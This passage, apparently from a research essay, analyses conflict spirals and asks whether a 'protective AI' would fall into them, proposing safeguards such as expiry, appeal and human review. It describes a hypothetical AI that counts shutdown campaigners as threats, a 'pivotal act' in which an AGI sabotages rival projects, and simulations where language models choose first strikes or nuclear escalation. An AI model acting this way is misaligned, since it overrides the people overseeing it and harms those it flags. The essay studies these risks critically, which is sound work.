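Each of two groups is either normal or bad, as in their 2024 model, but here the groups take turns acting over many generations. Now and then a group misreads a peaceful act as an attack, and a normal group that thinks it has been attacked usually attacks in return. Each generation sees the conflict but does not know when it began or who started it.

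Let μ₀ be the chance that the other group is bad, as judged before any conflict, and π the chance that a group misreads a peaceful act. After t rounds in which a mistake could have started the conflict, a group that sees an attack should put the chance that the other is bad at

μₜ = μ₀ / (μ₀ + (1 − μ₀)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)).

If μ₀ is 10% and π is 5%, an attack in the first round raises the estimate to 69%. An attack in the third round raises it only to 44%, and one in the sixth to just under 30%, because there have been more chances for a mistake to start the fighting. If a group is willing to risk a peaceful act once the estimate is below 30%, it will try one in the sixth round. Cooperation then resumes if the other group is normal, and lasts until the next misreading.

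Rarer misreadings can make conflicts longer. If the chance of a misreading falls to 1% and the payoffs stay the same, the wait grows from six rounds to 26, because an apparent attack is much better evidence of bad intent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that as misreadings become extremely rare, spirals start less often but last so long that the share of time spent in conflict does not fall to zero unless the groups' initial suspicion of each other also becomes very small.

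The result depends on forgetting. If a group knew that the fighting began when the other side misread the group's peaceful act, it would learn nothing from the attacks that followed and would go back to cooperating. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that cycles continue if groups remember a limited number of past events, including old grievances. They also cite a rival model by Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, in which information builds up and the groups end in either permanent war or permanent peace.

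Their examples of long conflicts that stopped include the one in Northern Ireland, where a ceasefire began in 1994, and Colombia's civil war, which ended with an agreement in 1957. These cases fit the model but do not test it, since exhaustion, outside pressure or a change of leaders could also have ended the fighting.

A designator can fail to escape the loop in two ways. First, it may believe that it never misreads anybody. With π at zero, the formula's estimate rises to 100% after the first apparent attack and stays there, so the designator would see no reason to try a peaceful act. Second, it may tolerate less risk than it already sees. The model assumes that both groups start out trusting enough to cooperate. A police force does not meet that condition if it thinks a man has a 1% chance of planning a bombing and will leave him alone only if the chance is below 0.1%. The force's estimate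 can drift back to 1% as his resistance loses its value as evidence, but it will not fall any lower, so the force will go on restricting him.

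## Whether a protective AI would fall into the loop

A protective AI is an AI system with the standing task of preventing serious harm to people and some power to act on its own judgement. Predictions of how such a system would behave are projections from theory, from games that language models play, and from the ways agencies and companies flag people today. None of the present-day cases described below documents a full loop run by an AI system.

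Governments already use AI to flag and watch people. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares systems from six countries, including licence-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a Chinese policing platform. It examines how officials and companies design, run and oversee these systems, rather than whether the people flagged became hostile.

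### Why it might stay out of the loop

Some of the human errors behind the loop are mistakes in arithmetic or record-keeping that software could avoid. A protective AI could keep separate figures for people the authorities restrict and people they leave alone, which would avoid the tenfold error described earlier. It could also estimate the growth ratio before each new measure and hold back if the estimate was close to one.

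A protective AI also need not rush to protect itself. Jervis's policeman in the dark alley may die if he hesitates, but operators can restore an AI from a backup. This helps only when the AI itself is the target. If a suspect may be about to shoot a bystander, the AI has as little time to decide as the policeman does.

Better targeting would give fewer harmless people a reason for resentment. Suppose an AI system cut the imaginary screening test's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% and still caught 90% of the planners. It would flag about 100 harmless people instead of 9,999, and if one in a hundred of them turned hostile, the programme would make one enemy instead of 100. But the test would need a likelihood ratio of 9,000, and the court tools that Pollanen studied have ratios of 2 to 6. More data would not necessarily make such a ratio achievable, because police records partly reflect whom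 the police chose to watch.

A protective AI might also leave suspects alone and instead make attacks harder to carry out. For example, it could find and repair flaws in the software that runs a water plant before anyone exploited them. People who never meant to attack the plant would have nothing to resent, and in Jervis's terms, nobody could mistake the repair for an offensive measure. But nobody can protect a crowded street this way, and Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns inventions against which there may be no such defence.

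### Why it might fall in faster than people do

A protective AI could do all of these things, but its goal might give it little reason to. Some features of such a system would also make the loop worse.

A protective AI could act on many people quickly. Sania and colleagues note that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance, and cost is one of the limits on a police force. A force that flags 10,089 people but can visit only 200 will leave the rest alone, however suspicious they look, whereas software could freeze the accounts of all 10,089 in an afternoon.

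A human agency may also need months to get from a resident's rude answer to a bigger operation, because somebody has to write a report and somebody else has to approve the plan. An automated system could restrict a man in the morning, record his angry reply at noon and restrict his friends by the evening. At a growth ratio of 1.2, ten rounds multiply the number of new designations by about six, whether they take ten years or ten days, but people have little time to notice the growth if it happens in ten days. A fast system could also lift mistaken restrictions quickly, if its operators had set it up to look for them.

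People are also less likely to accept a restriction they cannot understand. By Kalyvas's and Sherman's reasoning, such a restriction would deter fewer people and provoke more. A man who loses his bank account because of a pattern in 400 variables does not learn what to stop doing, and his neighbours cannot tell why it happened to him and not to them.

Defenders of such systems can answer that human agencies are often just as opaque. Robert McDaniel got no clear explanation from the officers who came to his door in Chicago. A language model could at least answer a flagged person's questions at any hour. But its explanation might not match what triggered the flag, and a precise explanation would also let a real plotter learn what to avoid. Human review may not solve the problem. Sania and colleagues found that formal human oversight can fail in practice because the people who use a system do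 not comply with it.

The goal of preventing serious harm has no natural end, because some risk always remains. Suppose a system restricts everyone it expects to cause more than 0.01 deaths. Once it has done so, the most dangerous person left is just below 0.01. If the system counts only deaths and ignores the harm restrictions do, it has a reason to restrict that person too, then the next, until it has restricted everyone. Balfour described a similar problem when he complained that the gateways of India kept moving. Police forces also have open-ended goals, but budgets and courts limit them. Designers could give the system a stopping point by making it count each restriction as a harm, but they would have to decide how many restrictions are justified to save one life.

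Most worryingly, a protective AI could judge people dangerous because they oppose it. Suppose it estimates that it saves 1,000 lives a year, and that a campaign to switch it off has raised the chance of a shutdown next year by one percentage point. It would then calculate that the campaign causes an expected loss of 10 lives, twice the estimated danger of the man in the earlier detention example. The campaigners may have done nothing except collect signatures. The more lives the system saves, the more dangerous its critics will appear, and the people it has wrongly flagged have the best reasons to join them.

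This result depends on the system trusting its estimate of its own value. If it thought it was equally likely to save 1,000 lives a year or to cause 1,000 deaths, it would expect the campaign to cause no net loss of life. It could then treat a protest as evidence that it was making mistakes. Human officials find this hard, as Acheson's remarks about NATO showed, and a system trained by people might not do better.

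### Why predicting the anger is not enough

A system could foresee every reaction to its measures and take them anyway, as states do in what Van Evera calls tragic spirals. Suppose each restriction makes an average of 0.8 other people hostile, and the system restricts them too. It would end up restricting five people for each one it originally set out to stop. If its only goal is to prevent deaths, the policy has succeeded, because none of the five can now hurt anyone. Four of them would have been no danger if the system had not acted, but restricting them doesn't count as a loss under that goal.

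When the ratio is above one, a far-sighted system would have to choose between holding back at the start and restricting almost everyone, which leads towards total control. It might well hold back, but a system that underestimated the ratio or thought the first suspect could destroy a city might not.

Foresight also makes it possible to detain people before they become angry. In the earlier example, a police force that foresaw how detaining the man would affect his 100 friends and relatives might leave him alone. A system with enough capacity could instead detain all 101 people on the same morning and record a fall in danger, even though, on the example's figures, detaining the man alone had only about a one-in-ten chance of turning even one of the 100 into an attacker.

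Acting this early removes the evidence that could correct the forecast, as imposing a minimum did in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment. If the system detains a suspect's brother before he hears what happened to the suspect, nobody will find out whether he would have done nothing. The loop can then continue without any real reaction, because the system acts on the predicted one.

In simulations, language models can predict an opponent's moves without becoming more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The models reasoned in detail about what their opponents believed and would do next. Yet threats led to counter-escalation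 more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides were credible. No model chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. One model that looked passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline.

The rules of the simulation probably encouraged some of this. Every game ended with a winner, so the models had little reason to back down. The software sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that chose the action learned that the change was an accident. The models also kept their memory of major betrayals while their memory of ordinary moves faded. If Acemoglu and Wolitzky are right about why cycles of conflict end, remembering the worst events this way would make any conflict last longer.

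### Planning to stop others by force

Some people want a protective AI to act against whole AI projects, not just individual suspects. They fear that an unsafe AI could kill everyone, so they want the first team that builds a safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most intellectual work) to use it to shut down every other project. The AGI might hack into rivals' computers and destroy their data, or send small robots to wreck their chips. Supporters call this a "pivotal act".

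Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that planning such an act does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company with this plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, which makes other institutions less willing to work with it. As the company grows, its employees begin to distrust one another too. Some of them leave, and rivals learn that the company is prepared to invade their property. The rivals fear for their safety, so they race harder and take more risks, which looks like further proof that somebody has to stop them.

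Critch accepts that an unsafe AGI could cause human extinction, and he thinks humanity should develop ways to disable runaway AI hardware in an emergency. But he objects to AI developers planning to do this themselves. He thinks they wrongly assume they would have to act alone, when they could show alarming new capabilities to influential outsiders and help them regulate the technology.

Critch's critics doubt that governments would respond. Governments have not banned experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though that risk is easier to understand than the risk from AI and far less money is at stake. Other critics say that developers already have so many reasons to race that one company's intentions would add little. They also object that Critch lists the drawbacks of a forcible plan without comparing the plan with the alternative. If agreement among governments is nearly hopeless,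 a company might do better to act alone, even allowing for the enemies it would make. A milder position is that nobody should found a company for this purpose, but a well-meaning team that finds itself able to stop all the others should do so.

In response to the demand for a comparison, Critch argued that nobody can judge the act apart from the intentions that lead up to it, because a team cannot build such a capability without frightening others. Critch thinks the plan creates much of the danger, while his critics think the danger exists whatever anyone plans. Their disagreement resembles the one between the spiral and deterrence views.

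Supporters of a forcible act also need to explain what would happen afterwards. Every government would regard the team as an enemy, and countries could rebuild the chip factories. The AI would therefore have to keep holding off the world's armies or keep its governments on side. That is a much larger task than a single act of sabotage, and would give far more people a reason to resist. One critic on the other side of the debate, who had doubted that governments would ever act, conceded about a year later that they had moved slightly closer to restricting AI research. The concession slightly favours Critch, but both sides are relying on their judgement of how companies and governments behave.

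### First strikes between language models

The security dilemma between equals is easier to test than a pivotal act. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, gave language models a simple repeated game:

1. Two agents each choose to attack or do nothing, without seeing the other's choice.
2. The game ends as soon as either attacks. Otherwise it stops after ten rounds, but the agents do not know how many rounds there will be.
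3. The instructions rank the outcomes. The best is to attack while the other does nothing, followed by both doing nothing, then both attacking. The worst is to do nothing while the other attacks.

Chupilkin ran this game 20 times with each of four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini), then changed one feature at a time, for 320 games in total.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack | Attacks that came in the first round | Attacks by only one agent |
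|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 51 of 52 | 25 of 52 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 59 of 65 | 14 of 65 |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% | 60 of 80 | 28 of 80 |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 27 of 34 |

Most attacks came before either agent had seen the other do anything. GPT-5 explained one by writing that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". The police Biggs describes charge the crowd for a similar reason.

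When the agents knew the number of rounds, every game ended in an attack. In the tenth and final round, an agent has no future peace to lose, so attacking is the better choice whatever the other does. Both agents can work this out, so they have a reason to attack in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A protective AI with a standing task would not normally know when its work would end, so this result may not apply to it. It might apply if its operators announced when they would replace it.

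Non-binding messages reduced attacks by about a third. One GPT-5 agent proposed that either side give a round's notice before attacking, while another announced that it was attacking immediately. Chupilkin credits communication with building trust, but the timing makes this doubtful. As he describes the game, the agents could read each other's messages only from the second round onwards, and nearly all of the difference between the games with and without messages arose in the first round. Most of the reduction must therefore have come from the prospect of talking or the mention of messages in the instructions.

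The four models also behaved very differently. Across all versions, 96.3% of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, compared with 32.5% of Sonnet's. Sonnet never attacked in the two-agent games of unknown length, with or without messages, but always did when it knew the number of rounds. Developers have since released newer models, which may not behave like either.

The game cannot show whether a model would fall into the loop, because it stops at the first attack. No agent can retaliate, so none can mistake retaliation for proof that it was right to attack. A state that wanted only security would prefer peace to attacking a peaceful neighbour, but the game's instructions rank the attack above peace. In Kydd's terms both agents are greedy, so some attacks may reflect the aims the agents were given more than fear. The agents are also equally strong, unlike a protective AI and a suspect. Chupilkin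 warns against applying the results directly to states, and against treating the models' written reasoning as a sure guide to why they acted.

If the instructions matter this much, users may be able to make models less likely to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) tested this with a war game from an earlier study, in which all five models had been prone to sudden escalation. A small model, Mistral-7B, played eight nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear escalation. The researchers either lowered the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, or added a few dozen words to its instructions, and ran each version ten times.

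| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Request to plan for aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Request to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The research summary included the core of the security dilemma, that adversaries might see the model's weapons as threatening and misread its actions, but this made little difference to the model's behavior. The model became much less aggressive when it had to write down ways to de-escalate before acting. Ten runs of one small model are weak evidence, but the result fits the argument that understanding a spiral is different from having a reason to avoid it.

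This is the best experimental evidence that an AI could stay out of the loop, but it has two major limitations. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so the calmer model may just have done less, and a protective AI that did less might fail to protect anyone. Some escalation also remained. By the last day, the average score was 6.5 with the request to think about de-escalation, compared with 11.1 without any changes.

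### What agencies and developers do now

In March 2026 the FBI asked companies for information about software that could help its Threat Screening Center, which maintains the American terrorist watch list. The magazine Reason obtained the procurement documents and reported on them in July. One of six requirements was "Predictive Modeling Using Enhanced Data with Traceable Lineage". The system would compare new data with existing records to predict where in other databases it might find more relevant information.

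Reason interprets this as a plan to predict who might be a terrorist. The passage it quotes is vaguer, and could describe a tool for learning more about people already on the list. A request for information is also an early step that may never lead to a purchase. If the FBI did use similarity to find new suspects, the list could grow without anybody reacting, just as the records grow in Ensign and colleagues' model. A harmless person on the list would draw the FBI's attention to other harmless people who resembled him.

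The political setting makes some critics more nervous. Reason reports that the center is shifting its attention from Islamist terrorism to domestic dissent. The FBI's request mentions a presidential memorandum, NSPM-7. According to Reason, this is probably a 2017 directive about sharing watch-list information, rather than the 2025 memorandum of the same name, which tells agencies to look at threats that include "anti-capitalism" and hostility to traditional views on family and religion.

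Police have also begun to flag people who oppose AI. *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a December 2025 bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a unit inside the Philadelphia police that shares intelligence with other agencies. In it, the center warned that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers. It cited social media posts, including one by somebody who wanted to "burn down" data centers and others that referred to a fictional revolt against machines in the novel *Dune*. The center admitted that it had no specific information about plans to attack data centers in the area, but it still listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and protest that the US Constitution protects, as an indicator of risk.

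This case is relevant because human analysts treated lawful opposition to AI as a sign of possible violence, although no AI system had a stake in the matter. That holds whether or not the police used AI to flag people. If such a bulletin causes a protest, an analyst who learned from it that protest is a warning sign will count the new protest as another one. Sledge and Biddle do not report that this happened.

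AI developers also flag their own users. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it scanned ChatGPT conversations for signs that someone was planning to harm others, and said it might tell the police about "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI Says It’s Scanning Users’ ChatGPT Conversations*. The company had typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's investigators wanted to refer far more, but its lawyers wanted to give more weight to privacy, and the company noted that an unannounced police visit could distress a young person and their family.

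In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user who had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees looked at the messages, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user because it did not see "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". In February 2026, according to police, Van Rootselaar carried out an attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died.

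Supporters of the deterrence view could fairly cite this case. The violent messages came before the ban, so the hostility seems to have existed already, and nothing in the reports suggests that the ban provoked the attack. The ban also did little to restrain the user, who opened a new account (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*). It is less certain whether a referral would have prevented the deaths, because the police had already visited the household several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns.

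OpenAI also chose not to report a Texas teenager who role-played a shooting at his own school and uploaded a map of the school and pictures of himself with a gun. Mint reports that employees know of no violence he has committed since. Any reporting rule broad enough to cover Van Rootselaar would probably have covered the Texas teenager too.

After the attack, OpenAI became more willing to involve the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the procedure. Automated tools flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context and decide whether to dismiss the flag, ban the user or investigate further. Users can appeal against a ban. The company notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but its criteria are flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a weapon or a time. Under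 OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, people who break the rules or bypass the safeguards may also lose access.

Referrals seem to have risen steeply. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) quotes a 30 October post in which OpenAI claims over 200 in the third quarter. A full year at that pace would bring more than 800, at least 27 times the old rate. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Much of the rise is probably a detection artefact, because OpenAI changed its practice after the shooting. It does not show that users had become more violent, or that earlier bans had angered them.

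The October post also announced measures that do not single out suspects. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. This can make attacks harder without treating any particular person as a threat. Another planned measure is closer to indiscriminate action. OpenAI wants to apply stricter limits to anyone its software predicts is under 18, even if their chats show no sign of violent intent. The burden is light, and most teenagers may not notice it.

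Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported two users to the police within about six weeks in 2026, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). In August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was the company's chief executive. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and he had not been charged when the newspaper reported the case in early September. The other user, a woman in Florida, wrote that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office and later that she had a new gun. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

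Brinsa does not think Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case, but he objects that it has not published the threshold it applies or said who makes the decision. In the August case, Anthropic was judging a threat against itself, so outsiders have reason to want a published rule even for a threat that explicit.

Neither case shows that the report made the user hostile, since both users had written their threats before they were reported. A report would be most likely to create hostility in someone who had meant no harm and was then visited by the police. OpenAI did not break down its 200 referrals, so outsiders cannot tell how many involved such people or how those people behaved afterwards.

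## Which safeguards break the loop, and what they cost

The growth ratio is the product of three numbers, so a safeguard can slow the loop by lowering any of them. Suppose the police force whose ratio rose to 1.2 adopts three safeguards, each of which cuts one of these numbers by a quarter: the number of people each raid affects, the share of those people who start to resist, and the share of resisters the police flag. Together, the safeguards lower the ratio to about 0.5, and the loop dies out. But supporters of the deterrence view think some safeguards would let attackers through.

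### Protecting targets first

A designator can often make an attack harder without deciding who might carry it out. Criminologists call this target hardening. A stronger lock on a chemical store, for example, adds no names to a list, so the lock's growth ratio is zero.

The main drawback is that attackers may switch to other kinds of attack. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Chenoweth 2012) cites Enders and Sandler's finding that metal detectors reduced airline hijackings but that hostage-taking increased afterwards. If detectors prevent 20 hijackings and 10 hostage-takings replace them, the number of attacks still halves. But if each hostage-taking kills twice as many people as a hijacking, the detectors save no lives overall. Dugan and Chenoweth add that no state could afford to make every kind of attack unattractive.

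Supporters of the deterrence view can also object that a lock leaves the attacker free to seek a weaker target. The objection is serious where there are many targets and they are hard to protect, as in a crowded street. The designator then has to act on people, but it can choose the least intrusive measure that suffices. If asking buyers for identification makes the chemical store safe enough, searching their homes only adds resentment.

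It is hard to decide which measures are sufficient. Since a protective AI's goal has no natural stopping point, people outside the system would have to set the acceptable level of risk in advance. Before restricting anyone, the system would have to record which milder measures it had considered and why each would leave the risk above that level. This would take time, and some attacks that a harsher measure would have stopped would succeed. It would also do little to restrain a system that overestimated the harm a suspect could do, since no mild measure seems sufficient against someone who might destroy a city.

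### Fair and explained treatment

Officials who have to deal with suspects directly can try to anger fewer of them by treating them with respect, letting them speak, deciding neutrally and showing trustworthy motives. Researchers call this "procedural justice". If Sherman is right about defiance, it should reduce the share of people who become resistant.

Police in Queensland, Australia, tested the idea at 60 roadblocks in 2009 and 2010. At 30 of them, chosen at random, officers gave the usual breath test, which took under 20 seconds. At the other 30, officers also told drivers that the stop was random, explained why drink-driving worried the police, asked for suggestions and thanked the drivers.

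According to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, a profile on a US government website that rates crime programmes, 17.4% of drivers who heard the longer script said the stop had changed their views of the police, compared with 12.5% of other drivers. For views on drink-driving, the figures were 18% and 15%. The survey did not record whether these views had become better or worse. *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett, Antrobus and colleagues, 2012) reports clearer but small benefits. Satisfaction was 0.18 standard deviations higher among drivers who heard the longer script, and self-reported compliance was 0.07 higher. A difference of 0.18 means that a random driver who heard the longer script would be more satisfied than one who did not about 55% of the time. Only 13% of the drivers returned the survey.

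A Scottish trial, reported in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015), found the opposite. The trial grouped 20 road policing units into matched pairs. One randomly chosen unit in each pair received a checklist of messages to give drivers and a leaflet to hand out. Drivers returned 816 of 12,431 questionnaires (6.6%).

| Drivers' rating | Change in units with the checklist | Change in other units | Difference |
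|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the stop | −0.04 | +0.14 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the officers | −0.02 | +0.13 | −0.15 |
| Satisfaction | −0.09 | +0.12 | −0.21 |

The evidence on fairness and satisfaction was weak, since those results were significant only at the 10% level, and the result for trust was not significant. Most of each gap came from ratings improving in the units without the checklist. The trial found no clear effect on drivers' general trust in the police.

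Scottish officers already explained their stops, and at least 80% of drivers gave them good ratings, so there was little room for improvement. MacQueen and Bradford suggest that the checklist may have made stops longer or made officers sound scripted. In their slides on the project, *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, they also note that such a measure is hard to separate from the organisation that delivers it.

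Neither trial shows whether fair treatment prevents hostility, because both measured drivers' opinions after routine stops. Drivers taking a breath test have not been told that they are suspected of terrorism. Opinions may also have little effect on behaviour. Research cited by the Council on Criminal Justice, an American policy organisation, found that people in some cities reported high compliance with the law despite having a very poor opinion of the police.

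Courtesy also takes time. In the Queensland pilot, giving the longer script to 300 drivers took up a whole four-hour operation and tired the officers.

A protective AI could easily produce polite messages, but the Scottish result is a reason not to rely on them. A more useful rule would require the system to tell each person what it had restricted, what they had done to prompt the restriction, and how they could end it. If the system could not name anything the person had done, its operators would have reason to doubt the restriction.

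### What resistance may count for

Even if people resist, whoever designated them a threat can avoid treating their reaction as proof that they are dangerous. One possible rule is that resisting a measure cannot by itself raise a person's estimated danger. Complaints, insults and missed appointments would not count, but acts that would be dangerous from anyone, such as attacking an officer or buying detonators, still would.

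The rule discards some real evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 restricted people, resistance properly raised the estimated chance that a person meant harm from 1% to 2.3%. If the police detained everyone above 2%, they would detain 304 people, seven of whom had meant harm. Under the rule, they would detain none of them. Supporters of the deterrence view would object that this leaves the seven subject only to the original restriction. The argument for the rule is that it also spares the other 297 from detention, which might make more than seven of them new enemies.

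The exception keeps the most useful evidence. Suppose 10% of hostile people and one in 10,000 harmless people buy detonators, and police restrictions don't change either rate. A purchase then raises the estimated probability that the buyer is hostile from 1% to 91%.

The rule discards more useful evidence when a measure is so mild that harmless people hardly ever resist it. If half of hostile people refuse a bag search but only 1% of harmless people do, a refusal should raise the estimated chance that someone is hostile from 1% to about 34%. A designator could make a further exception for such measures, but only after measuring how often harmless people refuse them. The case for the rule is based on this arithmetic and on experiments such as the one with the noise weapon, not on a field trial of the rule itself.

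The designers of a protective AI could limit the data it uses to calculate how dangerous someone is. Once the system had restricted him, it would exclude his later behaviour, except for acts on a list that people had written beforehand. The list would have to leave out lawful opposition to the system, such as signing a petition to switch it off.

The rule should also avoid rewarding resistance, which is the problem described in the incentives argument. A fixed penalty for anyone who refuses a lawful search would discourage refusals without treating each one as a sign of violence.

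### Expiry, appeal and review

A mistaken restriction can last for years if it continues until somebody decides to lift it. Suppose a police force adds 100 people a year to a watch list and removes nobody. After ten years the list has 1,000 names. If instead each entry expires after two years and the police find fresh evidence to renew one in ten, the list levels off at about 220 names.

When a designation expires, the agency that made it also finds out what happens when it stops acting against the person. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a peaceful act ends conflicts, but a police force that tolerates almost no risk may never try one. A fixed end date forces it to try, unless it has new evidence that does not depend on the person's resistance.

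The obvious objection to time limits is that a patient plotter can wait them out. Britain's Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011 limited certain restrictions on terrorism suspects to two years, after which the government needed evidence of new terrorist activity to impose them again. In 2021 Parliament raised the limit to five years. A longer limit makes waiting harder, but it can also keep an innocent person under restriction for longer.

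An appeal can correct a mistake sooner. Suppose all 10,089 people flagged by the imaginary screening test appeal, and reviewers clear 80% of the harmless people and, by mistake, 10% of the planners. This would free about 8,000 harmless people and nine planners, leaving about 2,000 harmless people and 81 planners under restriction. At two hours a case, the appeals would take about a dozen reviewers a year to complete.

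Appeals work less well if the body that made the designation hears them, because it has a reason to defend its decision. They also work badly if the reviewer sees a file full of the person's anger since the designation. A better procedure would give an independent reviewer the original evidence first. For a protective AI, the reviewer should not be another copy of the model, which would probably repeat the mistake. People would need the power to lift a restriction even if the system recommended keeping it, and enough time to examine its decisions rather than just approve them.

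A system could still flag people far faster than humans could review them. Its operators could limit restrictions to the number reviewers can handle, and let each one expire unless a reviewer confirms it within, say, three days. The limit would leave some suspects unrestricted in a real emergency. Without it, people might have a right to appeal that they could rarely use.

### Rewards for staying peaceful

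The measures described so far reduce the harm done to individuals. A designator can also try to convince a whole group that it means them no harm. In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to do this, which he called "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT:

1. One side announces a small concession and explains that it is meant to reduce tension.
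2. It makes the concession on schedule, without waiting for a promise in return, and lets the other side check.
3. It invites the other side to respond and continues for a while even if there is no response.
4. If the other side does respond, it makes larger concessions.
5. It keeps enough force to defend itself throughout, and answers an attack with a limited response.

In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union also made conciliatory moves, and by August the two countries and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. This sequence resembles Osgood's plan, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the year before, and they might have reached the agreement anyway.

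Osgood's early steps could be too small if, as Kydd argues, a concession is convincing only when it involves a real sacrifice. Suppose residents do not know whether their police force wants to protect or harass them. Their trust is worth 6 to either kind of force. The power to search homes without a warrant is worth 3 to a protective force and 10 to a harassing one, so only a protective force would give it up to gain trust, and residents who saw this happen could infer which kind they had. They could infer nothing from a leaflet that took 1 unit of effort, because either kind of force would send it. Kydd argued in a 2005 book that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made concessions that involved this kind of sacrifice and that they helped to end the Cold War.

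Dugan and Chenoweth compared rewards with punishment in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. They argue that punishment alone offers peaceful people nothing better than their present situation. They write the expected value of abstaining from terrorism as

q × U(x + G) + (1 − q) × U(x),

where x is the present situation, G is a reward for staying peaceful, q is the chance that the reward will arrive, and U is how much people value each outcome. Even a generous reward does little if people do not trust the government to deliver it.

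To test this, they used software to search 243,448 Reuters articles for Israeli government actions from 1987 to 2004, and research assistants corrected the results. They counted threats, arrests, curfews and killings as repressive, and talks, withdrawals and the lifting of curfews as conciliatory. Then they compared each month's actions with the number of Palestinian attacks in the following month, accounting for attacks in the previous four months. The data covered 1,208 attacks.

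| Period | Conciliatory actions a month | Repressive actions a month | Attacks after more conciliation | Attacks after more repression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First intifada, 1987–93 | 4.0 | 14.4 | Rose up to about 7 actions, then fell | No clear change |
| Oslo peace process, 1993–2000 | 10.2 | 12.9 | Rose up to about 12 actions, then fell | No clear change |
| Second intifada, 2000–04 | 8.1 | 29.9 | Fell | Rose |

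In a model of the second intifada, ten more conciliatory actions in a month were associated with about 42% fewer attacks the next month, and ten more repressive actions with about 23% more. Conciliation towards the general Palestinian population was followed by fewer attacks, but concessions to militants, such as releasing prisoners, had no clear effect.

The phrase "then fell" overstates the evidence from the two earlier periods. In the model, Israel needed about 15 conciliatory actions a month in the first intifada, and about 25 in the Oslo years, before it could expect fewer attacks than if it had taken none. It averaged four and ten. Dugan and Chenoweth suggest that a handful of concessions made Palestinians doubt Israel's sincerity, which fits Kydd's argument, and encouraged militants to push for more, which fits the deterrence view.

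A replication casts further doubt on the results for the first intifada. Alimi and Maney (2022), in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, used mainly declassified Israeli security records from 1987 to 1992, which they argue are more accurate than news reports because governments publicise concessions and try to hide repression. They found no support for the claimed effect of conciliation. Their study does not cover the second intifada, where the original evidence is strongest.

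The calm in that study may not have resulted from the concessions, because a government may make concessions when it expects a quiet month. Every month included some repression, so the study cannot show what conciliation alone would do. Because it counts arrests together with killings, it could also miss a benefit from arrests, which Kaplan and colleagues thought had reduced suicide bombings.

Rewards are also politically risky. *Carrots, Not Sticks* (Chenoweth and Dugan, 2012) suggests that Israeli leaders may have avoided conciliation because it seemed too risky for them. Extremists can also sabotage conciliation. If a government will lift a curfew only after three months without an attack, one bomber can keep it in place for everybody. A fixed schedule that depends on what most residents do would give him less power.

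Kydd's problem would be especially serious for a protective AI trying to reassure people, because software gives up nothing by making a promise. The AI's operators could instead remove a power it had used, such as the ability to freeze bank accounts in a district, and let outsiders confirm that it was gone. They would remove such powers on a published schedule, starting with those that affect the largest number of harmless people. The drawback is that the AI might later need a power it had lost.

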